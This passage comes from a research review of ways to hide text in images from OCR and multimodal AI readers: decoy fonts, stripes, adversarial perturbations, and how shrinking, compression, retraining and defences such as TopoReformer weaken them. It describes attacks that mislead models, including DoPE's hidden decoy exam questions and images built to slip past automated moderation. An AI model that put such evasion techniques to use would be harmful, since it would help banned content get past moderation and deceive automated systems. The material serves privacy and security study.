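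Shrinking can also happen by accident. Vohra and Xu (2026) found in *Know When to Zoom* that an 8000 × 6000 photograph reaches recent Claude models at less than a third of its original width. That is much milder than the eightfold reduction that exposed the hidden phrases, but a badge in a wide shot is already small. A model might therefore be able to read the same badge in a group photograph but not in a close-up.

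Anecdotally, some models have also read the hidden layer at full size. In the Hacker News discussion *Decoy Font* (2026), one user reported that GPT-5.6 found the second text after a hint, Gemini found part of it and Claude found none. Another posted a reply in which GPT-5.6 Sol gave both phrases from one of Mixfont's own examples. The reply also named the font, so the model may have recognised the example rather than read it. İncidelen and colleagues did not test Sol, and the two GPT-5.6 models they did test almost never succeeded. Eric Lu, who designed the font, told Dezeen that AI might be able to read it easily within months.

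### Hidden text in real pictures

People who post banned advertising use a similar trick to get images past automated moderation. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, collected 1,076 such images from a working moderation system, most of them profile photos. Web addresses, contact details and slogans are built into the broad light and dark areas of the pictures.

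Six people who transcribed the images averaged 98.6, where 100 is a perfect transcription. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2, Claude Opus 5 22.3 and Qwen3-VL-235B 24.4. In the examples Peng and colleagues show, the models answered that the image contained no text, which, unlike a refusal, gives a snooper no sign that anything is hidden.

Shrinking the images worked less well here than on Decoy Font. When the models received only a 40 × 40 pixel version of each image, Qwen's score rose to 66.9 and Gemini's to 44.9, but Claude's fell to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's to 6.3. One likely reason is that the İncidelen images contain a short English phrase and little else, while nearly all of the moderation images mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, often in a busy scene. Some of that text may be too small to read at 40 pixels.

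### Stripes, spacing and uneven ink

AIRRI, the system that Salaun and colleagues built for university assignments, keeps the letters in their normal shapes but makes the page harder for machines to read. It renders the text in 16-pixel type with extra space between letters and words, draws faint stripes across the page at a 25-degree angle, and gives each character a random opacity between 40% and 100%. It can also add specks of noise, but Salaun and colleagues left them out of the main test. They tested the system on the nine assignments and on 8th- and 12th-grade reading passages. The table gives the character error rate before and after protection.

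| Reader | Assignments, unprotected | Assignments, protected | School passages, unprotected | School passages, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9% | 55.9% | 7.3% | 81.1% |
| Tesseract | 2.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 38.8% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% | 48.1% | 0.8% | 90.4% |

Tesseract's character and word error rates on the assignments were both exactly 100%, which suggests that it output nothing. It still read many characters correctly on the school passages, so the same settings can prevent a program from producing any text on one set of pages but only reduce its accuracy on another.

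GOT-OCR2's word error rate did not rise on the assignments, and Salaun and colleagues describe this transformer-based reader as more resistant than the other two. But on the school passages, its word error rate rose from 6.9% to 91.5%. The assignment result probably reflects a faulty baseline. The paper reports that GOT-OCR2 misread 30.7% of the characters on clean assignments, but at most 2.1% in another experiment on assignment pages where some lines were attacked.

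When Salaun and colleagues applied each distortion alone at several strengths, stripes raised the character error rate most, by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for uneven opacity and 4 for noise.

Because the ChatGPT test used only the OCR output, it does not show what would happen if a student uploaded a screenshot instead.

### Attacks that see only the output text

The three black-box attacks that Salaun and colleagues adapted from classifiers are *hard-label* attacks, which use only the output text. The researchers tested them on the same assignments as the stripes, so the results can be compared.

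- RayS assigns every pixel a direction, brighter or darker, and uses a binary search to find the smallest change in those directions that alters the output. It then reverses whole blocks of pixels, large ones first, and keeps a reversal if a smaller change is now enough.
- SurFree starts from an image that the program already misreads and moves along circular arcs in search of a misread image closer to the original.
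- ADBA saves queries by skipping the exact measurement. It applies two candidate patterns at the same strength and, if only one of them changes the output, keeps that one.

SurFree never produced an image within the permitted distance. ADBA and RayS had almost no effect when each pixel could change by up to 16 of 255 levels. When the limit was 64 levels, a quarter of the full range and easy to see, ADBA raised the character error rate on the attacked lines of the assignments to 50% for EasyOCR, 58% for GOT-OCR2 and 49% for Tesseract. RayS raised it to only 11%, 26% and 11%. The weak results at 16 levels are consistent with the failed string-only search on DeepSeek-OCR, which allowed changes of at most 8 levels.

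These attacks often needed thousands of queries, whereas drawing stripes takes a single pass over the image. The stripes and spacing also caused more recognition errors in EasyOCR and Tesseract. ADBA was more effective against GOT-OCR2 on the assignments (58% versus 48%), but GOT-OCR2 misread about 20% of the characters in single lines even under the weakest attacks, apparently because it is designed for whole pages.

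### Models that learn the distortions

A visible distortion follows a repeatable procedure, so a snooper can generate unlimited training examples with known text. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, this way. They gave a frozen copy of the model a shrunken version of each image together with the correct text, and the model learned to match the copy's predictions from the original image alone. With 5,905 training examples, its score on the moderation images rose from 26.5 to 88.6, while its score on ordinary document questions fell from 95.9 to 93.0.

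*ArmorOCR* applies the same idea to more kinds of distortion. Its frozen copy receives whichever transformed view makes the text easiest to read, such as a rotated, flipped or resized one. A second stage of training rewards the model for locating the text and reading it correctly. Its benchmark, AdvSpot, contains 383 real-world images with 13 types of hard-to-read text. It includes only text that two annotators marked and transcribed in the same way.

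Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on AdvSpot from 29.8% to 57.1%. The best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 47.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 22.9%. The gains varied greatly by type.

| Type of text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text blended into an AI-generated scene | 5.7% | 82.9% |
| Letters built from symbols | 0% | 68.6% |
| Letters encoded in lines | 2.9% | 54.3% |
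| Lines, dots or textures laid over text | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Mirrored text | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Letters with split, cut or covered strokes | 30.0% | 26.7% |

Each type has only 30 to 35 examples, so one example changes a score by about 3 percentage points, and the two small declines mean little. But training evidently did not help with low contrast or damaged strokes. Damaged strokes resemble Zhang and colleagues' cut characters, so cut characters may be harder to learn than stripes or blended text.

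Changing the pattern may not keep text unreadable to machines for long. The same paper tested the trained model on 400 readable images with patterns not in its training data, such as checkerboards and crosshatching instead of stripes and dots. Accuracy rose from 7.5% before training to 59.3% after. These patterns were new versions of kinds of distortion the model had trained on, so a completely new kind might still work until someone trains a model on that too.

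On SmuggleBench, another collection of text that evades moderation, the average score rose only from 13.3 to 17.1. The score for AI-generated illusions rose from 0 to 8.2, far below the 82.9% on the corresponding AdvSpot type. The two benchmarks score answers differently, but the gap suggests that success on one collection of hidden text may be a poor predictor of success on another.

A company could afford the training, but a casual snooper could not. The first stage produced more than half of the AdvSpot gain and took 17 hours on 16 accelerators. The second stage took 18 hours on 128 accelerators. The trained model needed less than a second per question, so running it over a large collection of photographs would be practical.

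### From rendered text to photographs

Zhang, İncidelen, Salaun and their colleagues all tested computer-rendered text. The moderation images and AdvSpot are real pictures that people posted or collected, so they are better evidence of what models fail to detect in practice. But in many of them, someone had designed the lettering to be hard for machines or added it digitally. None of these studies took ordinary photographs of signs, labels or badges, distorted the text in them, and compared how well people and machines could read it before and after.

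Someone who has only a photograph of a parcel label can't easily use most of these methods. Cut characters and double layers require new lettering, so the protector would have to erase the printed address and redraw it. Stripes are easier, since any photo editor can lay them over the label. AdvSpot gives some reason to expect stripes to work on multimodal models, because GPT-5.6 Sol read only 3% of its overlaid text and Gemini 3.6 Flash read 33%.

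Mirroring is even easier, because it can be applied to the whole photograph. In a controlled test in *ArmorOCR*, Qwen3-VL-8B read 99% of ordinary text but only 2% of the same text mirrored. It located the mirrored text just as accurately, so it failed only at reading. But a snooper can recover the original photograph in full by flipping the picture back.

These methods suit people who control the lettering, such as a designer making a poster or someone sending a message as an image. As with tiled backgrounds, a distortion in the printed object will appear in every photograph of it.

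### The cost to people

People can score well on reading tests and still need a good deal of effort to read the text. Participants in the study by İncidelen and colleagues could take as long as they liked and view the screen from any distance, and they knew that an image might contain more than one text. Someone glancing at a badge has none of these advantages. One Hacker News commenter had trouble reading Decoy Font at all.

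People may not be able to read text that researchers assume is legible. Peng and colleagues asked two people to read HC-Bench, an existing set of 56 images with hidden text, and allowed them to squint. The two recovered the text in 35.7% of the images on average. A model's failure on such a set is therefore weak evidence that people read hidden text better than machines do.

AIRRI measures machine errors carefully but does not test how well people can read its pages. Its evidence on readability comes from interviews with four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology. All four found vertical stripes readable and diagonal ones unreadable, and one explained that diagonal stripes "break up the letterforms". They also accepted moderately uneven opacity. However, the main test used stripes at 25 degrees, so its high error rates may come from pages that people would struggle to read.

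A distortion that stops machines from reading text can also make the text inaccessible to blind people. They may use a screen reader, which speaks the text on a page aloud, and for text inside a picture they depend on the same recognition software that the protector wants to defeat. Doty raised this objection to a web font that disguised the underlying characters, in a 2015 post to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C. He wrote that nobody with limited vision who used a screen reader would be able to read the text.

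*DoPE* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides altered questions inside exam files, so that a student sees the real exam while a model that processes the file receives a decoy. The paper reports that this stopped or misled models in 96.3% of attempts. A screen reader also takes its text from the file, so a blind student might hear the decoy even though the visible page is unchanged. The method has no equivalent for photographs, because a picture of the exam contains only what is visible.

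Sighted people depend on machine reading too. A traveller who points a translation app at a striped sign, or someone who photographs a letter in a language they don't know, may get nonsense or nothing. Unlike a friend looking at a parcel label, these people can't read the text themselves. A protector could attach a plain-text description, but software that collects text could read that as well.

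## What happens to the protection after the photograph is published

A photograph rarely reaches a reader as the protector saved it. A platform may shrink and compress it, someone may pass on a screenshot, and a determined snooper may filter it or keep it until a better model comes out. Most measurements of these effects concern faces, image editing or location, but they are still relevant to the parcel photograph because shrinking and compression change pixels in the same way whatever the picture shows.

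### Rounding, shrinking and compression

Saving the file can undo a faint perturbation. In *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017) perturbed photographs of people's heads to stop a network recognising them. The network recognised 87.8% of the unaltered pictures. DeepFool, an attack that stops at the network's first error, cut this to zero. But when they resized the pictures to their original dimensions and rounded the pixel values to whole numbers, recognition rose to 51.8%, and blurring raised it to 72.5%. A variant that continued past the first error, with the same limit on the size of the perturbation, held recognition to 4.0% after rounding and 22.2% after blurring. Xu and colleagues' attack on scene text readers also stops at the first error, so it may be just as fragile.

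Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels. At a quarter of the original width, each new pixel is roughly the average of 16 old ones. If the perturbation moved each of those 16 up or down by 8 levels at random, the changes mostly cancel and leave a typical change of 2. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that shrinking by a factor of s in each direction leaves only 1/s² of the energy (the mean squared change) of such noise. The paper studies perturbations that stop AI editors from altering a photograph. In a test on 2-megapixel pictures, shrinking the picture to half its width halved one perturbation's effect on the edited result, and shrinking it to a third reduced the effect by 72%.

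Text-recognition software often shrinks its input further. If a line of the parcel label is 160 pixels high and the software scales it to 32, only 4% of the energy of pixel-by-pixel noise remains.

JPEG compression removes fine detail. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. With the standard settings at quality 75, the step size for brightness is 8 for the flat tone and 50 for the finest pattern. A perturbation that adds 20 to the strength of the finest pattern usually disappears, because 20/50 rounds to zero, while the same amount added to the flat tone mostly survives.

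Studies disagree about how much compression and resizing weaken the protection. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) reports that compression at quality 75 and halving the size both partly suppress perturbations on portraits, some much more than others. *PREEMPT* (2026) reports that cropping and resizing had the largest effects, while compression, blurring and brightness changes had only minor ones. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) presents a perturbation that keeps multimodal models from identifying where a photograph was taken, and reports that compression barely weakens it at quality 75 and weakens it only a little at 50.

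The disagreement probably reflects how the perturbations were built. Compression is likely to remove most of the effect of fine noise but may remove little of the effect of broader patterns. The only comparable figures for text are for Deng and colleagues' background tile, which compression weakened but did not defeat.

### Preparing for these changes

A protector can include the expected changes in the optimisation. The standard technique, expectation over transformation, minimises

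average over t of attack loss(t(x′)) + λ × ‖x′ − x‖²

Here t is a random change, such as a resize, a blur or a compression, and the average covers many such changes. A perturbation that works only at one exact size no longer scores well. Xu, Feng and colleagues use a version of this method when they average over dimmed and rescaled copies of identity cards.

If the photograph will only be shrunk, and the protector knows by what factor, they can compute the perturbation on a shrunken copy and then enlarge every changed pixel into a block. Averaging each block returns the original value. Guo and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, no other perturbation with the same pixel limit does better at that size. But the effect weakens at other sizes. On a measure of how much the perturbation disrupted the edit, one published method, computed at one megapixel, scored 0.189 when the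 photograph was shrunk by a factor of 2 and 0.077 at a factor of 8.

Averaging over many sizes helps, but protection can still be weak at the extremes. In Guo and colleagues' test, a perturbation optimised this way scored between 0.47 and 0.52 up to a scaling factor of 6, then 0.38 at 8. Their method, SRIM, calculates the range of likely factors from the size of the photograph (1.7 to 7.1 for 12 megapixels) and uses most of its steps on the sizes where the protection is currently weakest. On two recent editors, its worst result was 2.3 to 2.4 times as strong as the best earlier method's. But SRIM needs the editor's image encoder, and nobody appears to have tried it against a text reader.

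Surviving compression requires similar changes. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that move the perturbation into patterns broad enough to survive a platform's processing. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) does this to stop people from training deepfake generators on someone's pictures, and its pattern remains recognisable at JPEG quality 50. The protected picture's reported quality of 32.7 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 6 levels per pixel, twice that of Xu and colleagues' targeted attacks on scene text. The paper calls the change imperceptible in its example, but broad patches of shading would be easier to notice on a plain white label.

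A screenshot combines several kinds of damage. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) imitates one by shrinking the picture to 75% of its resolution, compressing it at quality 70 and enlarging it again. Enlarging restores the pixel count but not the lost detail. Photographing a screen or a print adds tilt, uneven light and imperfect focus. The perturbed identity cards that misled Baidu after being printed and photographed had pixel changes of up to half the full range, so a perturbation may have to be highly visible to survive such damage.

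### Filters and TopoReformer

A snooper who suspects a perturbation can also try to remove it. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* lists three kinds of countermeasure for text readers: processing the image first, detecting tampering with the text, and general defences such as retraining. Random noise, for example, removed nearly all of ImageProtector's refusals.

Filters are less effective against strong, visible patterns. Shao, Shi and colleagues made tests that websites could use to keep out automated visitors, described in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021). They mixed pixels from a true and a false character, placed the result on a picture and then added a computed perturbation. They tried 15 standard filters with six networks, and no combination recognised more than 18% of single characters. People read 91% of four-character tests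 correctly, but the pictures were visibly distorted.

TopoReformer, the defence that Kumar and colleagues presented in November 2025, tries to rebuild the character. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Kumar and colleagues train it on unperturbed characters, so it learns to reproduce the shapes that characters normally have. Its loss is

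reconstruction error + λ × topological loss

The topological loss uses a batch of training images. It measures the distance between every pair, links pairs within a growing threshold, and records the distance between each pair whose link joins two separate groups. It penalises the autoencoder if those pairs are closer together or further apart in the compressed form. Because the loss compares whole images, it preserves the shape of an individual character only indirectly, although the paper explains the idea in terms of strokes and loops. A second network, the reformer, adjusts the reconstruction to suit the classifier.

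The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, on single handwritten digits (MNIST) and letters (EMNIST). The last three rows are adaptive attacks. BPDA substitutes a smooth approximation for the parts of a defence that block gradients, and EOT stands for expectation over transformation.

| Perturbation | Digits, no defence | Digits, TopoReformer | Letters, no defence | Letters, TopoReformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
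| Carlini–Wagner, strong setting | 4.3 | 75.2 | 33.9 | 68.8 |
| PGD, strong setting | 96.6 | 97.6 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Fast gradient sign, strong setting | 96.6 | 97.5 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| EOT | 3.4 | 90.7 | 1.4 | 73.3 |
| BPDA | 4.4 | 15.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| EOT and BPDA combined | 3.2 | 64.7 | 1.4 | 58.9 |

The defence undid much of the damage from Carlini–Wagner. PGD and the fast gradient sign method had barely affected the digits, so there was little to repair. BPDA still succeeded on 81% of digits and 84% of letters. Strangely, adding EOT made it weaker. A protector who knows the defence can use BPDA alone, so the BPDA figures are the better guide to what such a protector can achieve.

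Kumar and colleagues also tested the watermark attack FAWA on words, using the five scene text readers that Xu and colleagues attacked. Cleaning whole words did not work, so they cut each word into characters, cleaned each one and rejoined them. The share of characters read correctly rose from 47–75% to 65–86%. At 80%, a reader misreads one or two letters in a typical eight-letter word, which a spelling checker could often correct. But these words came from a text generator, and cutting a tilted, blurred address into single letters would be much harder.

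### Training the reader on protected pictures

A snooper can also train the text reader on perturbed images labeled with the correct text. *ArmorOCR* did this successfully with many visible distortions, but no recent study appears to report how well it works for faint perturbations and current scene text readers.

The older CAPTCHA study suggests that training a network to read perturbed text is difficult. After training on perturbed characters, five networks recognised only 2% to 18% of the CAPTCHA characters, although they scored 90% to 98% on their training data. With 55 possible characters, random guessing would get about 2%. However, the training perturbations came from a standard one-step attack and lacked the mixed characters of the real CAPTCHAs. Shao, Shi and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 hand-labelled examples of the real CAPTCHAs. Average accuracy on new backgrounds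 was still only 2% to 11%, so a website could defeat a trained network by changing the CAPTCHA backgrounds.

A snooper who has the protection software can train a model on the perturbations it produces, and someone who has already published a photograph can't change it in response. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, did this kind of training with Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that perturb portraits so that a face recogniser built from them fails on later, unaltered pictures. The programs raised an ordinary recogniser's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%, but a recogniser trained on such perturbations found the programs' users no harder to recognise than the average person. A separate detector spotted perturbed pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so using such a program can itself attract attention.

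Adversarial training usually has to prepare a model for attackers who will adapt to it. The perturbation in a published photograph cannot change, which, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out, makes the snooper's task much easier. They suggest that secret randomness for each user might prevent a model trained on one person's perturbations from overcoming another's, but they say that how to design such a method is an open problem.

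### Reused patterns and practical limits

Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, looked for methods that ordinary people could use on photographs they store online. A method had to work without help from the service or access to its model, need little computation and storage, leave pictures recognisable, and let the owner recover the original.

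One method adds the same pattern to every picture. Preparing the pattern took 13 hours on a desktop computer, and adding it cut the share of faces a commercial service recognised from 87% to under 6%. But because the pattern is reused, a snooper can estimate it by taking the median of each pixel across many protected pictures, which tends to cancel out the faces and leave the pattern. Removing an estimate made from ten pictures brought recognition back to about 70%. A pattern tiled behind a page of text is probably even easier to estimate, since one screenshot contains many copies.

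Rajabi and colleagues' second method gives each picture its own overlay, made by shuffling blocks from a few ordinary images with a secret key. Common filters did not significantly help the recogniser. In a test on pictures of objects, a network retrained on overlaid images classified 32% of such images correctly, compared with 68.5% of clean ones. At the recommended setting, the original photograph makes up only 45% of the blended image. A face may remain recognisable, but an address in small type may become unreadable. The researchers did not test legibility on people.

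Researchers conclude that perturbations, unlike encryption, do not yet come with provable guarantees. A snooper may find a filter that the researchers did not try, or use information outside the picture, such as where someone shared it and with whom.

### A game between protector and reader

Oh and colleagues had earlier proposed a limited guarantee based on game theory. In their model, the protector chooses how to compute the perturbation and the recogniser chooses how to process the picture. Each knows the other's options but not the other's choice. The protector can prepare the perturbation for a particular operation, which the researchers call vaccination. Vaccinating against blurring, for example, cut recognition of blurred pictures from 22.2% to 5.8%.

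Each side has six options in the full game, but only two per side matter in the solution. The table shows how many people the network recognised.

| Protector prepares for | Recogniser adds noise | Recogniser blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Shifts, noise, blurring and cropping together | 5.2% | 9.5% |

A protector who always prepares for blurring keeps recognition to at most 8.6%. Choosing at random, with a 61% chance of preparing for blurring and a 39% chance of preparing for everything, does slightly better. If the recogniser adds noise, recognition is then 0.61 × 8.6 + 0.39 × 5.2, or about 7.3%. Blurring gives almost exactly the same rate, so switching between them does not improve recognition.

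This guarantee holds only if both sides use the same known, fixed network and the list of options is complete. If the protector does not know that the recogniser can add noise, preparing for blurring seems to limit recognition to 5.8% but actually allows 8.6%. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that new technology may add options that the model can't account for in advance.

The game also limits the recogniser to one option. Someone reading the parcel label could try all of them and keep whichever output matches a real street. This would succeed at least as often as the best single option, and probably more often.

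### The argument from timing

In reality, the protector has to choose the perturbation before anyone trying to read the photograph chooses a model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues base a general argument on this order, and it also applies to the parcel photograph.

1. Once someone has copied the published photograph, the protector cannot change the perturbation in that copy.
2. The snooper can keep the copy and choose a reader later.
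3. Some later reader will probably be able to read the text despite the perturbation.
4. The text will still be sensitive at that time.
5. Therefore, a perturbation that works today does not ensure that the text will remain private.

The first two steps are hard to dispute for a public photograph. How long the text stays sensitive depends on what it is. A tracking number may be useless within weeks, but a home address can remain sensitive for years.

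Studies of image classifiers and face recognition suggest that later models can overcome older perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations against four image classifiers that were among the best in 2015. The perturbed pictures misled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones. An updated version of Fawkes from April 2021 failed against MagFace, a face recognition model published a month earlier. Later models can have weaknesses of their own, but they only have to withstand the perturbation already in the picture.

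Their main experiments concern poisoning, in which the perturbed pictures become training data. Hiding text is a form of evasion, in which the model reads the perturbed picture itself. They note that evasion normally favours the attacker, who can adapt the picture to a model already in use. Publication reverses the usual order, because the snooper can choose the model after seeing the picture. The experiment with older classifiers is the closest evidence because it tests evasion directly.

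Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with text readers. A similar result is likely, because their accuracy on difficult photographs has improved greatly. Damaged strokes, which *ArmorOCR*'s training did not help with, might protect text for longer than faint noise.

### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Many people who post photographs want to stay out of a database that some company is building now, and are not worried about a patient, skilled snooper. Such a company may run one cheap text-recognition program over each picture, store the output and delete the picture. The perturbation has worked if it makes that program fail, even if a better one comes out next year.

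This reply is strongest when few people use perturbations, because a company then loses little by ignoring their pictures. If the practice spreads, adapting becomes worthwhile. It may also require little extra computation. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a system that runs its most accurate face recognition model first and uses a more robust one only when the first result has low confidence. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures went through both. If a robust text reader needed 50 times as much computation as the standard one and ran on 2% of pictures, total computation would only double. A perturbation that produces a confident, plausible error, such as a different street name, might avoid the second reading for a while. For faces, they found that this approach also fails eventually.

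A perturbation that makes text harder for machines to read helps someone who would have posted the photograph anyway. It can do harm if it persuades people to publish text they would otherwise have covered. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see the same danger in face protection.

### Altering the object instead of the file

Perturbing one photograph does not protect the same text in other people's photographs. A shop sign or a parked car may appear in hundreds of pictures, and a single unprotected one can reveal the text. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* describes CamPro, which works in the camera sensor to obscure people's identity before an image is stored, but it protects only pictures taken with that camera. A pattern on the object itself avoids this limit. The owner could replace the pattern when text-recognition systems improve, but pictures already taken would still show the old one.

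The law can prohibit this on licence plates. Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes bars people from altering a plate's original appearance or putting any coating, covering or other material on or around it that "interferes with the ability to record any feature or detail". The section lists interference with legibility separately, so on a literal reading it would cover a film that stops cameras from reading the plate even if people still can.

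The wording about recording is not new, according to the FPCA's *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025), an article for the state's police chiefs. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) raised the penalty for a knowing violation from a noncriminal traffic infraction to a second-degree misdemeanour. The governor approved the bill on 19 May 2025, and it took effect on 1 October, according to the Florida Senate's history of *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025). The bill also made it a separate second-degree misdemeanour to buy or possess a device meant to obscure plates, a first-degree misdemeanour to sell one, and a felony to use one to help commit a crime or escape arrest.

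These provisions concern plates and devices for vehicles, not photographs. Their wording does not stop a Florida driver from perturbing the plate in a photograph advertising the car for sale, but putting a film with the same pattern on the plate itself could lead to a criminal charge.
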